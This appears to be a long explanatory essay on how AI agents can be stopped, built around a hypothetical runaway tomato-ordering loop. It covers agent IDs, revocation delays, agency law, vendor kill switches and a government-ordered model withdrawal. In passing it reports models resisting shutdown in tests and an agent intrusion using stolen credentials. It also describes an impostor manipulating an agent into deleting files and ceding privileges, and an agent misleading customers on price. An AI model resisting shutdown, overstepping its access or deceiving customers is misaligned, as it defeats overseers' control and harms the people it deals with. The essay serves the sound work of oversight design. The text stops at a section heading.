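Failure often involves people as well as equipment. Perez recounts that at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators misread control-room alarms and a gas release killed four workers.

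Abuse is harder to recognize, because a company that blocks a rival's agent can nearly always cite security. Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that private firms acting as public enforcers can gain "unaccountable authority" if lawmakers design their role badly. Anonymous access to a switch also invites abuse. One British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a year.

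Impostors have already deceived AI agents. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent obeyed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Attackers can also disable a switch. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

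A design that reduces one of these risks often increases another.

| Design | If a switch fails | If a holder misuses its power | If an impostor gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | Nothing else stops the agent | Nobody else can step in | One stolen credential is enough, though there is only one to guard |
| Any of five may halt | Four others still work | Any of the five can halt a rival's agent | Any of five stolen credentials is enough |
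| Three of five must agree | The other four can still halt, but have less room for disagreement | Three must collude to force or block a halt | The impostor needs three credentials |
| All five must agree | No halt is possible | Nobody can halt alone, but anyone can protect an agent it profits from | The impostor needs all five |
| The agent stops unless one holder keeps renewing its permission | The agent stops | The holder can halt by doing nothing | Blocking the renewals is enough |

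If a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing each holder's credentials, independently of the others, the any-one rule raises the yearly risk of a fraudulent halt to 4.9%. Requiring two approvals cuts it to 0.1%. But waiting for the second approval would have cost the wholesaler 12,000 euros a minute.

Designs that stop an agent unless its permission is renewed have old precedents. British railway rules of 1898 required a driver who ran over a warning detonator to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. These designs protect against a broken switch, but a lost connection alone can halt a healthy agent.

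A compromise would let any one holder impose a short pause but require a second holder to extend it. A false or fraudulent halt would then last minutes instead of hours, unless the holder or impostor kept pressing the switch. But if the second holder is asleep when the pause runs out, the faulty agent starts buying tomatoes again. Cboe's rule on expiring blocks has the same weakness.

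## Identifying the agent that has to be stopped

Suppose the marketplace decides at three in the morning to stop only the tomato orders. It has to know which agent instance (one running copy of an agent, with its own user and history) is sending them. It also needs that instance's delegation chain, or trucks will keep leaving the haulage depot. Someone also has to be responsible for the agent, in this case the wholesaler, and the marketplace has to reach a person there who can end the program.

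When one of these links is missing, either nobody stops the agent or others are stopped with it. If the wholesaler runs separate agents for tomatoes, milk and packaging through one login, the marketplace can block all three or none. If the agent pays from an anonymous stablecoin wallet, there is no firm to call. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 affected every user because the company could not sort them by nationality, as Perez explains. Knowing the firm isn't enough if nobody there acts, as NYSE found with Knight.

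### An agent of unknown origin

The target of a harmful agent can sometimes stop it without knowing whose it is. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an autonomous agent system inside its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company removed the intruder and revoked the stolen credentials. It also reconstructed what happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, but still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

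OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later, more or less by accident. It had found Hugging Face credentials during an internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realized that both companies were looking at the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible.

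Hugging Face could respond to the attack without knowing who ran the agents because it controlled the systems under attack, much as a marketplace controls its own order book. But it couldn't shut down the agents at their source, or ask anyone else to. Its detailed log showed what the agents did, but not who ran them. A credential that both companies happened to recognize linked the agents to their operator.

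### How finance identifies who is behind an order

Financial firms use several identifiers, and only some of them help while trading is still going on.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organization. Regulators introduced it after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, when it was hard to tell who had dealings with which part of the bank. A public database gives the name and address behind each code and often the parent company. In the EU, a broker must obtain an eligible client's LEI before carrying out a trade it has to report. However, the code identifies only the firm, not the individual programs it runs.

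EU rules fill that gap by requiring flags on orders. A trading venue must be able to tell which orders came from an algorithm, which algorithm produced them, and who initiated them. Members attach one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that executed it. Because the codes arrive with the order, a venue could single out a faulty algorithm while it is still trading. Identifying a person or client may take longer, since many venues accept a short number in the order and a separate file later that shows whom the number stands for.

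The US Consolidated Audit Trail is the closest thing finance has to a record of a delegation chain, but regulators can use it only after the fact. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, after regulators had needed months to reconstruct the "flash crash" of May 2010. Brokers and exchanges report each order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and listed options, and the system links the reports so that regulators can follow an order from broker to broker and on to the exchange. The reports are due at 8 a.m. on the next trading day, which for a failure like Knight's would be almost 22 hours after the faulty trading ended.

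### Giving each agent an ID

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for every instance of an AI system. The basic ID has one part shared by all instances of the system and another unique to each instance, just as each Boeing 747 has its own tail number. The ID can also include or link to other information, such as past incidents, the deployer's name, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

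In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site can cancel the access token it gave the agent, but the agent can move on to new sites, and nobody can tell that all the complaints concern the same agent. If the agent has an ID, the complaints reach its deployer under one number, and the deployer can shut down that instance alone. This only works if sellers can trust the ID, so nobody must be able to alter it in transit, forge one in another firm's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent.

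An agent's ID does not necessarily show who is responsible for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", in which someone verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a license plate. The comparison fits because other drivers see only a number, while the authorities can look up the owner. A trusted intermediary could likewise hold the wholesaler's identity and reveal it only when a seller has a claim.

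In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. Companies have so far built more modest systems.

### Signed requests and Visa's protocol

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft internet standard for signing web requests. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then admit, slow down or block requests linked to that address.

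A valid signature shows that the sender held a key published at the address, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. It also may not identify a single instance of the agent. If a shopping assistant signs requests for all its users under one address, a store that blocks the address blocks all of them. A separate key for each user would be more precise, but Meunier and Major warn that others could use it to track that user.

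Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signing method and adds a registry of approved agents. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a request can indicate what the agent intends to do and whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant, and it can include payment details. The merchant, or the company that delivers its web pages, then checks the signature against Visa's registry. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents this as a way to separate legitimate agents from malicious bots.

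A merchant learns much more from Visa's approval than from a bare web address. But the first specifications apply only to Visa's own network, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. The wholesaler buys on invoice, so it might never need Visa's approval.

### Following the delegation chain

None of this applies to the haulage agent. The two dominant protocols for connecting agents are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for using tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, for working with other agents. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol to complement them, points out that when one agent hands a task to another, neither protocol checks the first agent's authority, limits what the second may do, or records the handover. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no protocol can prove which person authorized an action after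 three or four handovers. The paper also cites a survey in which only 24.4% of organizations reported full visibility into communications between agents.

Newer designs use a chain of signed permissions. In *NostrAgent* (2026), each permission names its recipient, what the recipient may do and when the permission expires. It also points to the permission above it. If the wholesaler revokes its purchasing agent's permission, a depot that checks the haulage agent's permission finds the revoked one further up the chain and turns the truck away. But if one agent in the chain passes on a permission with no limit on resources, restrictions from higher up no longer bind the agents below.

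The haulage agent also works for other customers, who shouldn't lose their deliveries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that revokes a single link in the chain and keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent line of authorization remains valid. That protects the other customers, but if the wholesaler's milk agent has hired the same haulage agent, the milk agent's authorization also remains valid. The permissions therefore need enough detail to distinguish a milk run from a tomato run.

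### Registration in 2026

Registers are meant to connect an agent to someone who answers for it, but some do this better than others. A draft published through the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, describes a card on which an agent's provider lists the agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. In the tomato case, a marketplace could compare the declared rate with the 30 orders a minute, although the provider fills in the card itself.

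ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, assigns each agent a number and keeps separate registers of customer feedback and independent checks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that this identity is a token its owner can transfer. A seller who trusts an agent's number because of its good record may therefore be dealing with a new owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends credentials that expire, that state what the agent may do, and that the agent cannot pass on.

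Two proposals go further and would tie registration to the law. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization but not who is legally responsible for it. They want an independent register that links each agent to at least one identified legal person, and they think organizations should admit only registered agents. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton suggests making it mandatory to register the wallets that agents control. That would cover the anonymous stablecoin buyer, if the authorities could find the wallets.

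### How long a revocation takes

A revocation has no practical effect until sellers find out about it, whatever it means in law. If the wholesaler's agent signs its requests and an employee withdraws its key ten minutes into the loop, the withdrawal won't stop sellers from accepting new requests until they learn of it.

Websites keep a copy of the list of valid keys instead of fetching it for every request. In an example from Meunier and Major, the copy is good for 24 hours. If the marketplace refreshed its copy just before the employee withdrew the key, it will keep accepting that key for almost a full day. If the timing is random, it will accept the key for another 12 hours on average.

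The marketplace can add to the delay if, instead of checking every signature, it checks one and issues a session token that the agent sends with later requests. The draft standard recommends that a signature last no more than 24 hours. If the token also lasts 24 hours and is issued just before the old key list expires, the total delay reaches 48 hours. The table shows what the loop could order in that time, at 30 orders a minute and 400 euros each.

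| Marketplace's practice | Longest delay | Orders accepted after revocation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key list for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 150 | 60,000 euros |
| Keeps it for an hour | 1 hour | 1,800 | 720,000 euros |
| Keeps it for 24 hours | 24 hours | 43,200 | 17.3 million euros |
| Keeps it for 24 hours and issues 24-hour session tokens | 48 hours | 86,400 | 34.6 million euros |

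The sellers would run out of tomatoes long before the last row, and the wholesaler would normally end the program. The delay matters most when revocation is the only option, such as when a thief is using a copy of the key on another server.

Meunier and Major state that their draft contains no revocation mechanism, and a provider has no way to tell websites to refresh their copies of its key directory early. One remedy would be to send each revocation directly to the firms that rely on the credential. Another would be to issue permissions that last five minutes and stop renewing them when an agent has to be stopped, though an outage at the issuer would then stop every healthy agent too. Under the draft standard, by contrast, a website that can't reach the key directory keeps its old copy, so that an outage at one provider doesn't cut off all its agents.

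Even a prompt revocation may leave work to do, as *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) argues about the gateways between agents and their tools. If the marketplace has twenty tomato orders queued when the notice arrives, it still has to cancel them.

### Cheap, stolen and revealing identities

Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest users and accept that an agent can abandon one web address and set up another. This matters less for faults like the wholesaler's, because an agent stuck in a loop usually has no reason to change its name. But a list of blocked identities is nearly useless against a thief. A marketplace could instead limit unknown agents to, say, ten orders a day. At 400 euros an order, one new identity could then do 4,000 euros of damage a day, but a hundred could do 400,000. The limit therefore works only if new identities are hard to obtain, for example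 because each requires a deposit or a check on the firm behind it.

Theft is harder to deal with, because a stolen credential points to an innocent firm. The draft standard requires only that a signature cover the website's name and the signer's address, so anyone who intercepts such a signature can reuse it on the same site until it expires, even for a different order. Owners may also lend their IDs, or pass on goods they bought with one, which Chan and colleagues compare to buying alcohol for minors. They conclude that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation. An ID is probably enough for a short pause, since a mistake does little harm, but billing the wholesaler for 300 lots of tomatoes should require more evidence.

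An ID that stays with an agent across marketplaces also exposes its user. Suppliers who shared their records could work out what the wholesaler buys, from whom, and when it is running short. The same objection has come up in finance, where the SEC in February 2025 exempted brokers from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the Consolidated Audit Trail because of the risk from a data breach. Agents could use a different identifier on each marketplace, and an intermediary could link the identifiers when needed. The marketplaces would then depend on that intermediary to notice an agent that misbehaves a little on each of them.

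Whoever runs such a register can use it as a kill switch. If most merchants admitted only agents on Visa's list, Visa could stop an agent at all of those merchants by deleting one entry, whereas Amazon's block on Muse applied only to Amazon. Denton sees the concentration of payment networks as an advantage because a few firms can observe and block so much, but that concentration also makes a wrongful removal more damaging.

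A register's operator can also be careless about whom it admits. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Competing registers would weaken any one operator's power over agents, but operators might also compete by checking applicants less. As with other switches, a rule could limit the operator to short suspensions and require an outside body to approve anything longer.

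## The principal: the person or firm the agent acts for

Once a marketplace knows whose agent is misbehaving, the obvious step is to ask the principal to stop it. The case for leaving the kill switch with the principal rests on four premises:

- The agent acts by the principal's authority, so the principal may withdraw that authority.
- The principal knows what it wanted the agent to do.
- The principal pays for the agent's mistakes, so it has a reason to stop them quickly.
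- The principal's stop affects no one else's agent.

If all four were always true, nobody but the principal would need a switch. They hold to different degrees for the food wholesaler and for a consumer who lets a shopping assistant pay from a bank account.

### Authority, and what the law means by an agent

The principal's right to stop an agent is part of the legal definition of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". The principal can revoke the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, though it may owe damages for breaking that promise. The main exception is a power given as security. If the wholesaler borrows money and gives the lender's agent the power to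 sell its stock after a missed payment, that power protects the lender, so the wholesaler generally can't revoke it while the loan is outstanding.

These rules apply to agents that are persons. According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be an agent in law, even when it serves as a go-between. The wholesaler's program is therefore closer to a tool, and its orders are arguably the wholesaler's own messages. The wholesaler may certainly switch off the program, but will find it harder to disown orders the program has already sent. A consumer's position is different if a company runs the assistant, because the company is a legal person and can be the consumer's agent.

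In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note to clients, the law firm Goodwin expects common-law principles to fill gaps in statutes when a user and a platform dispute an agent's authority. A court could well apply the same principles to the wholesaler by analogy.

### Orders placed after the wholesaler presses stop

An agent has actual authority while it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act. This authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it, or when the agent should realize from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. A human buyer would know after the first order that the wholesaler didn't want 299 more, so the agent probably lacked actual authority for most of the 300 orders before anyone pressed stop.

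An agent has apparent authority when the seller reasonably believes it has authority and the principal's own conduct caused that belief. The wholesaler's conduct includes opening the account, giving the agent its credentials and paying for earlier orders. Apparent authority continues after the principal revokes the agent's actual authority, until the seller can no longer reasonably believe the agent has it. Blycha and colleagues cite the English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a man had presented his wife to a trader as authorized to buy for him. His insanity later ended her actual authority, but he still had to pay the trader, who did not know he had become insane.

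| When the seller accepts the order | Actual authority | Apparent authority | Is the wholesaler probably bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revocation | Only for the tomatoes it wanted | Yes | Yes |
| After the revocation, before the seller learns of it | No | Yes | Yes |
| After the seller learns of it | No | No | No |
| At any time, if the seller has good reason to suspect a fault | No, for the duplicates | No | No |

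If the employee who notices the loop ends the program at 3:10, there are no later orders to dispute. If the employee only revokes its authority, and the program keeps running until the sellers find out at 3:15, the wholesaler is probably bound by another 150 orders, worth 60,000 euros. Sellers that store old credentials may take much longer to find out.

The wholesaler's best defense may be to argue that a seller who received all 300 identical orders in ten minutes should have suspected a fault. That argument is much weaker if the agent spread the orders over 60 sellers, because each saw only five. The test of what a seller should reasonably suspect was also written for people, so it is unclear how it applies to a seller's AI agent.

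Suppose a thief runs a copy of the agent in the wholesaler's name. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the wholesaler can be liable for sellers' losses if it knows they are relying on the copy and takes no reasonable steps to warn them. A private spending limit may not protect the wholesaler. When the agent buys without revealing whom it acts for, the wholesaler can't rely on limits that a seller would have had no reason to expect. A cap built into the program is safer because it blocks the order, so the wholesaler doesn't have to dispute it later.

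Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own system, suggest agreeing in advance on what counts as notice. The wholesaler's contract with a seller could provide that a revocation binds the seller as soon as a shared register records it. Binding sellers without such a contract would require legislation.

### Agents that the agent has engaged

A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of its work for the principal. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent hires a Spanish buying firm to find more tomatoes. If the agent had authority to appoint the firm, the firm becomes the wholesaler's agent too, and the wholesaler can revoke the firm's authority directly. But a revocation takes effect only when the firm has notice of it, so if the wholesaler tells only the purchasing agent, the firm may keep buying.

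Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. This is little use to the wholesaler, because the agent that appointed the firm is the wholesaler's own program, which has no money to pay damages.

The haulage company is probably an independent contractor, not a subagent. Ending the purchasing agent's authority doesn't cancel the haulage contract, so the wholesaler has to cancel the trucks separately and may owe a fee. It can cancel them at three in the morning only if it has a list of everyone its agent has engaged.

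### Knowing what was wanted

The wholesaler knows how many tomatoes it can sell, but its agent has only the information the wholesaler gave it. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the traveler's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler never said the connection had to be possible to make because that seemed too obvious to mention.

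Principals often discover their requirements when they see a result they don't want. They are therefore good judges of a purchase, but usually after the agent has made it. A consumer can see a bad flight connection in the itinerary, but can't detect an inflated price without repeating the search that the agent was supposed to save them.

In a firm, the person who knows what the agent was supposed to do may not be able to see the system that shows what it is doing. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that pays a supplier twice using a real employee's login. In the security team's tools, this looks like an authorized user doing an authorized task. Someone in the accounts department might recognize the second payment as a mistake, but probably has no kill switch.

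### Who pays when a consumer's agent gets it wrong?

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose through unauthorized electronic transfers from their bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

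The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer allowed. Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer permitted, the consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers until notifying the bank.

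Suppose a shopping assistant with access to a consumer's bank account buys twelve pairs of running shoes instead of one. The regulation defines a "person" as an individual or an organization, which leaves two ways to describe what happened. Either the consumer gave account access to the company that runs the assistant, or the consumer made the transfers using the assistant as a tool. The transfers are not unauthorized under either description, so the bank doesn't have to refund them on that ground.

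Stopping the assistant in its app may therefore not be enough. If the setting fails and the assistant pays again, the consumer is still liable unless they have also notified the bank. Notice counts even outside business hours, but the regulation doesn't require banks to answer the phone around the clock. After notice, further transfers by the assistant's operator count as unauthorized. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that the bank can then charge the consumer for any part of them only if it had earlier disclosed, among other things, whom to notify.

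Lawyers and bankers differ on how clearly this rule covers AI agents. Goodwin calls the question "largely settled" between users and banks, whether the third party is human or AI, but cites no court that has applied the rule to an AI agent. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes the rule's application as uncertain and warns that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. When the paper appeared in January, federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance.

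The rule's wording seems to favor Goodwin's view, at least for simple mistakes. Fraud is a harder case. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief got the means of access from the consumer by fraud or robbery, but it doesn't address a dishonest seller who tricks an agent into paying with access the consumer willingly gave the agent.

A consumer who pays by credit card can dispute the charge for goods they didn't accept, and the merchant usually bears the loss, according to Goodwin. Firms have less protection. If an American wholesaler and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the wholesaler even if nobody there authorized it.

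So principals usually pay for their agents' mistakes, and firms especially have good reason to want a working switch. But principals can lose only what they have, which limits this incentive. If the tomatoes bankrupt the wholesaler, the sellers bear the rest of the loss.

### Stops that affect other people

A consumer who stops a shopping assistant rarely affects anyone except the seller, but a firm may have thousands of customers who depend on its agent. In February 2026, members of a consortium on AI in finance questioned whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Their example was a switch that shuts off one system and impedes payments across the whole financial system. This was the members' view, not the Bank's. A bank that shut down its own payments agent would be acting within its rights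 as principal, but other people's wages and rent could still go unpaid.

A principal may hesitate for the same reason. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kolt's observation that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause large losses. They suggest narrowing the agent's permissions first. The wholesaler could set the agent's tomato budget to zero and leave the milk orders running, if it can tell which purchases are causing the problem.

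### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26(5), a firm that uses such a system must monitor it. If the firm has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

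Many shopping agents fall outside these rules because buying things isn't a high-risk use under the Act. The high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, and the Act also covers AI in certain regulated products. An agent that decides whether a person qualifies for credit would normally be high-risk, but one that orders tomatoes would not. The Act's duties for users also don't apply to consumers who use an agent for personal, non-professional purposes.

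Requiring purchasing agents to stop in a "safe state" would be useful. If a wholesaler's agent stops after sending an order but before recording it, it may send the same order again when an employee restarts it.

### What firms can press in 2026

Firms can also buy a kill switch. On November 3, 2026, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released one that blocks an agent from reaching its AI model, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). The agent's traffic has to pass through a gateway between the agent and the model, where the switch blocks it while leaving the model available to everyone else.

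In the tomato loop, if the program's retry code is resending the order without calling the model, the orders will continue after an administrator presses the switch. PYMNTS reports that an agent cut off in this way keeps running but can't act, which would not be true in that case.

CrowdStrike (2026) also advertises that the switch terminates malicious agents in real time and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organization. That would end the tomato loop whichever part was faulty. But EconoTimes reports that terminating agents on a firm's own computers was still a planned feature with no release date, so a buyer should test what the switch does before relying on it.

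Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, puts the control outside the agent's software. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Gives Banks a New Way to Stop AI Agents* (2026), it lets a firm stop agents even when the software directing them fails to keep them within bounds. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, which makes a switch that works without the agent's cooperation more attractive.

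Blycha and colleagues explain that each agent on the platform runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Sentry, a hardware design within the platform, monitors the agent from a processor separate from the agent's computer. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave the sandbox. Restarting a sandbox gives the agent new credentials and invalidates the old ones, including any copies someone has made.

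The tomato agent never tries to leave its sandbox and buys an approved product from approved sellers, so Sentry would have no reason to quarantine it. A person would have to notice the orders and shut down the sandbox. CrowdStrike says it is developing a tool that learns an agent's normal behavior and flags departures from it, even when the agent breaks no rule. That tool would be better suited to the tomato agent's buying loop, provided a person or another system acts on the alert.

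### When the principal is the wrong holder

Most firms still depend on a person to stop an agent. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 11% of organizations automatically blocked an agent that overstepped, PYMNTS reports, and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous year. A switch that an administrator must operate is too slow for the tomato loop, and members of the Bank of England's consortium warned that agents may act too fast for ordinary escalation to a manager.

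A principal may also be awake, well informed and happy with what the agent is doing. Blycha and colleagues discuss Kolt's example of an agent that runs an online business profitably through dubious practices. Such an agent can mislead customers about prices while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved partners. Its principal gains from every sale and has little reason to press stop before a customer or a regulator complains. In the tomato loop, the wholesaler's and sellers' interests mostly align once the fault is known, but here someone other than the principal needs the power to intervene.

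A principal's ability to stop its agent also depends on who controls the servers. The wholesaler can end its own program, but a consumer who turns off an assistant in an app relies on the company that runs it to carry out the request. Firms that rent their agents are in a similar position. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that financial firms have limited control over changes that outside suppliers make to their AI systems, often at short notice. An agent that has behaved well may be running on a different model a few days later, and the principal may learn of the change only from the agent's orders.

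## The model developer

The developer of a rented model can also stop serving it altogether. The wholesaler's purchasing agent would then get no response from the model, and its program would have no new instructions to carry out.

### Accounts, patterns of use and whole models

A developer can suspend a customer's account or one of its API keys, the secret codes that the customer's programs send with each request. Suspending a key stops only the agents that use it, so a wholesaler that gives every agent its own key loses only one agent when the developer suspends a key.

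The developer can also block a pattern of use without closing the account. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to the Claude Fable 5 model, the company notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent whose request is blocked can therefore keep working, but the weaker model makes the decision. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones.

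The broadest way to stop agents is to withdraw a model version from everyone. Developers routinely do this with old versions. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 for retirement on June 15, 2026, after which requests for them would return an error instead of automatically switching to another model.

After an error, an agent may retry, give up, alert someone or try another model, depending on its program. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has ordered tomatoes and is about to book a truck when the developer suspends its key. The seller still packs the tomatoes, because the order is already in the seller's system, which the developer can't access. But no truck comes to collect them. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can therefore cost the wholesaler more than letting it finish.

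### Faults that only the developer can see

Suppose an update to a model makes agents misread a common form of order confirmation. Each affected firm sees a glitch in its own purchasing and looks for the cause there, much as Knight's engineers searched their own code. The developer serves all these firms, so it could notice that thousands of accounts began repeating orders on the same day. Only the developer can then restore the previous version of the model, which would fix the fault without stopping any agents.

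But the developer has to be looking for such faults. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A system that watches for cyberattacks would probably ignore 300 orders for tomatoes. Even a developer that noticed the orders might not know they were a mistake.

The nearest equivalent to a model developer in finance is a company that sells risk-control software to a broker, but the broker has to keep control. A model developer has a kill switch because the model runs on its servers, whether or not anyone thought it should have one.

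### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented use of a developer's kill switch began with an order from the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

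Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called the administration. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

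A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Americans were still allowed to use the models, but the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company withdrew both models from everyone.

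Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. It got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The cutoff itself was evidently fast, and talks with officials may explain some of the delay. During that delay, the tomato loop would have generated orders worth 3.3 million euros.

Companies that resell access had to act too. Amazon's cloud division told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Vercel told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return.

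Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the reasons for it. It argued that the reported technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm. It added that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

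Anthropic later found in tests that even less capable models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one case in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Even if Anthropic was right about the risk, the exchange shows how hard it is to rely on a developer to stop its own product three days after launch.

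Anthropic restored access in stages. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, first on Anthropic's own services. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Perez notes that the reopening was gradual and depended on evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restore access.

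### What happened to the models' users

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The law firm Steptoe quotes an open letter in which security leaders complained that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

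Some agents kept running on a substitute model. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), from a company that sells content-management software, explains that agents on its platform had moved automatically to Opus 4.8 and would stay there unless customers switched them back. Those agents could therefore remain off their original model after the order that stopped it had ended.

A substitute can also fail without anyone noticing. *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* (Kondratiuk, 2026) describes running a critical workflow on a backup model the next day. Readers who discussed the results pointed to a mismatch in the format the models use to call tools, and to steps that silently did nothing. If a step failed silently, the wholesaler's agent could record an order it never sent. A format mismatch could be worse. If it kept the backup model from reading order confirmations, a stop meant to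 prevent harm could cause the tomato loop.

The total damage was probably modest. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that the models were only three days old, so most companies had not yet built them into their products. A withdrawal after a year of use would be much more disruptive.

### Keeping a stop narrow

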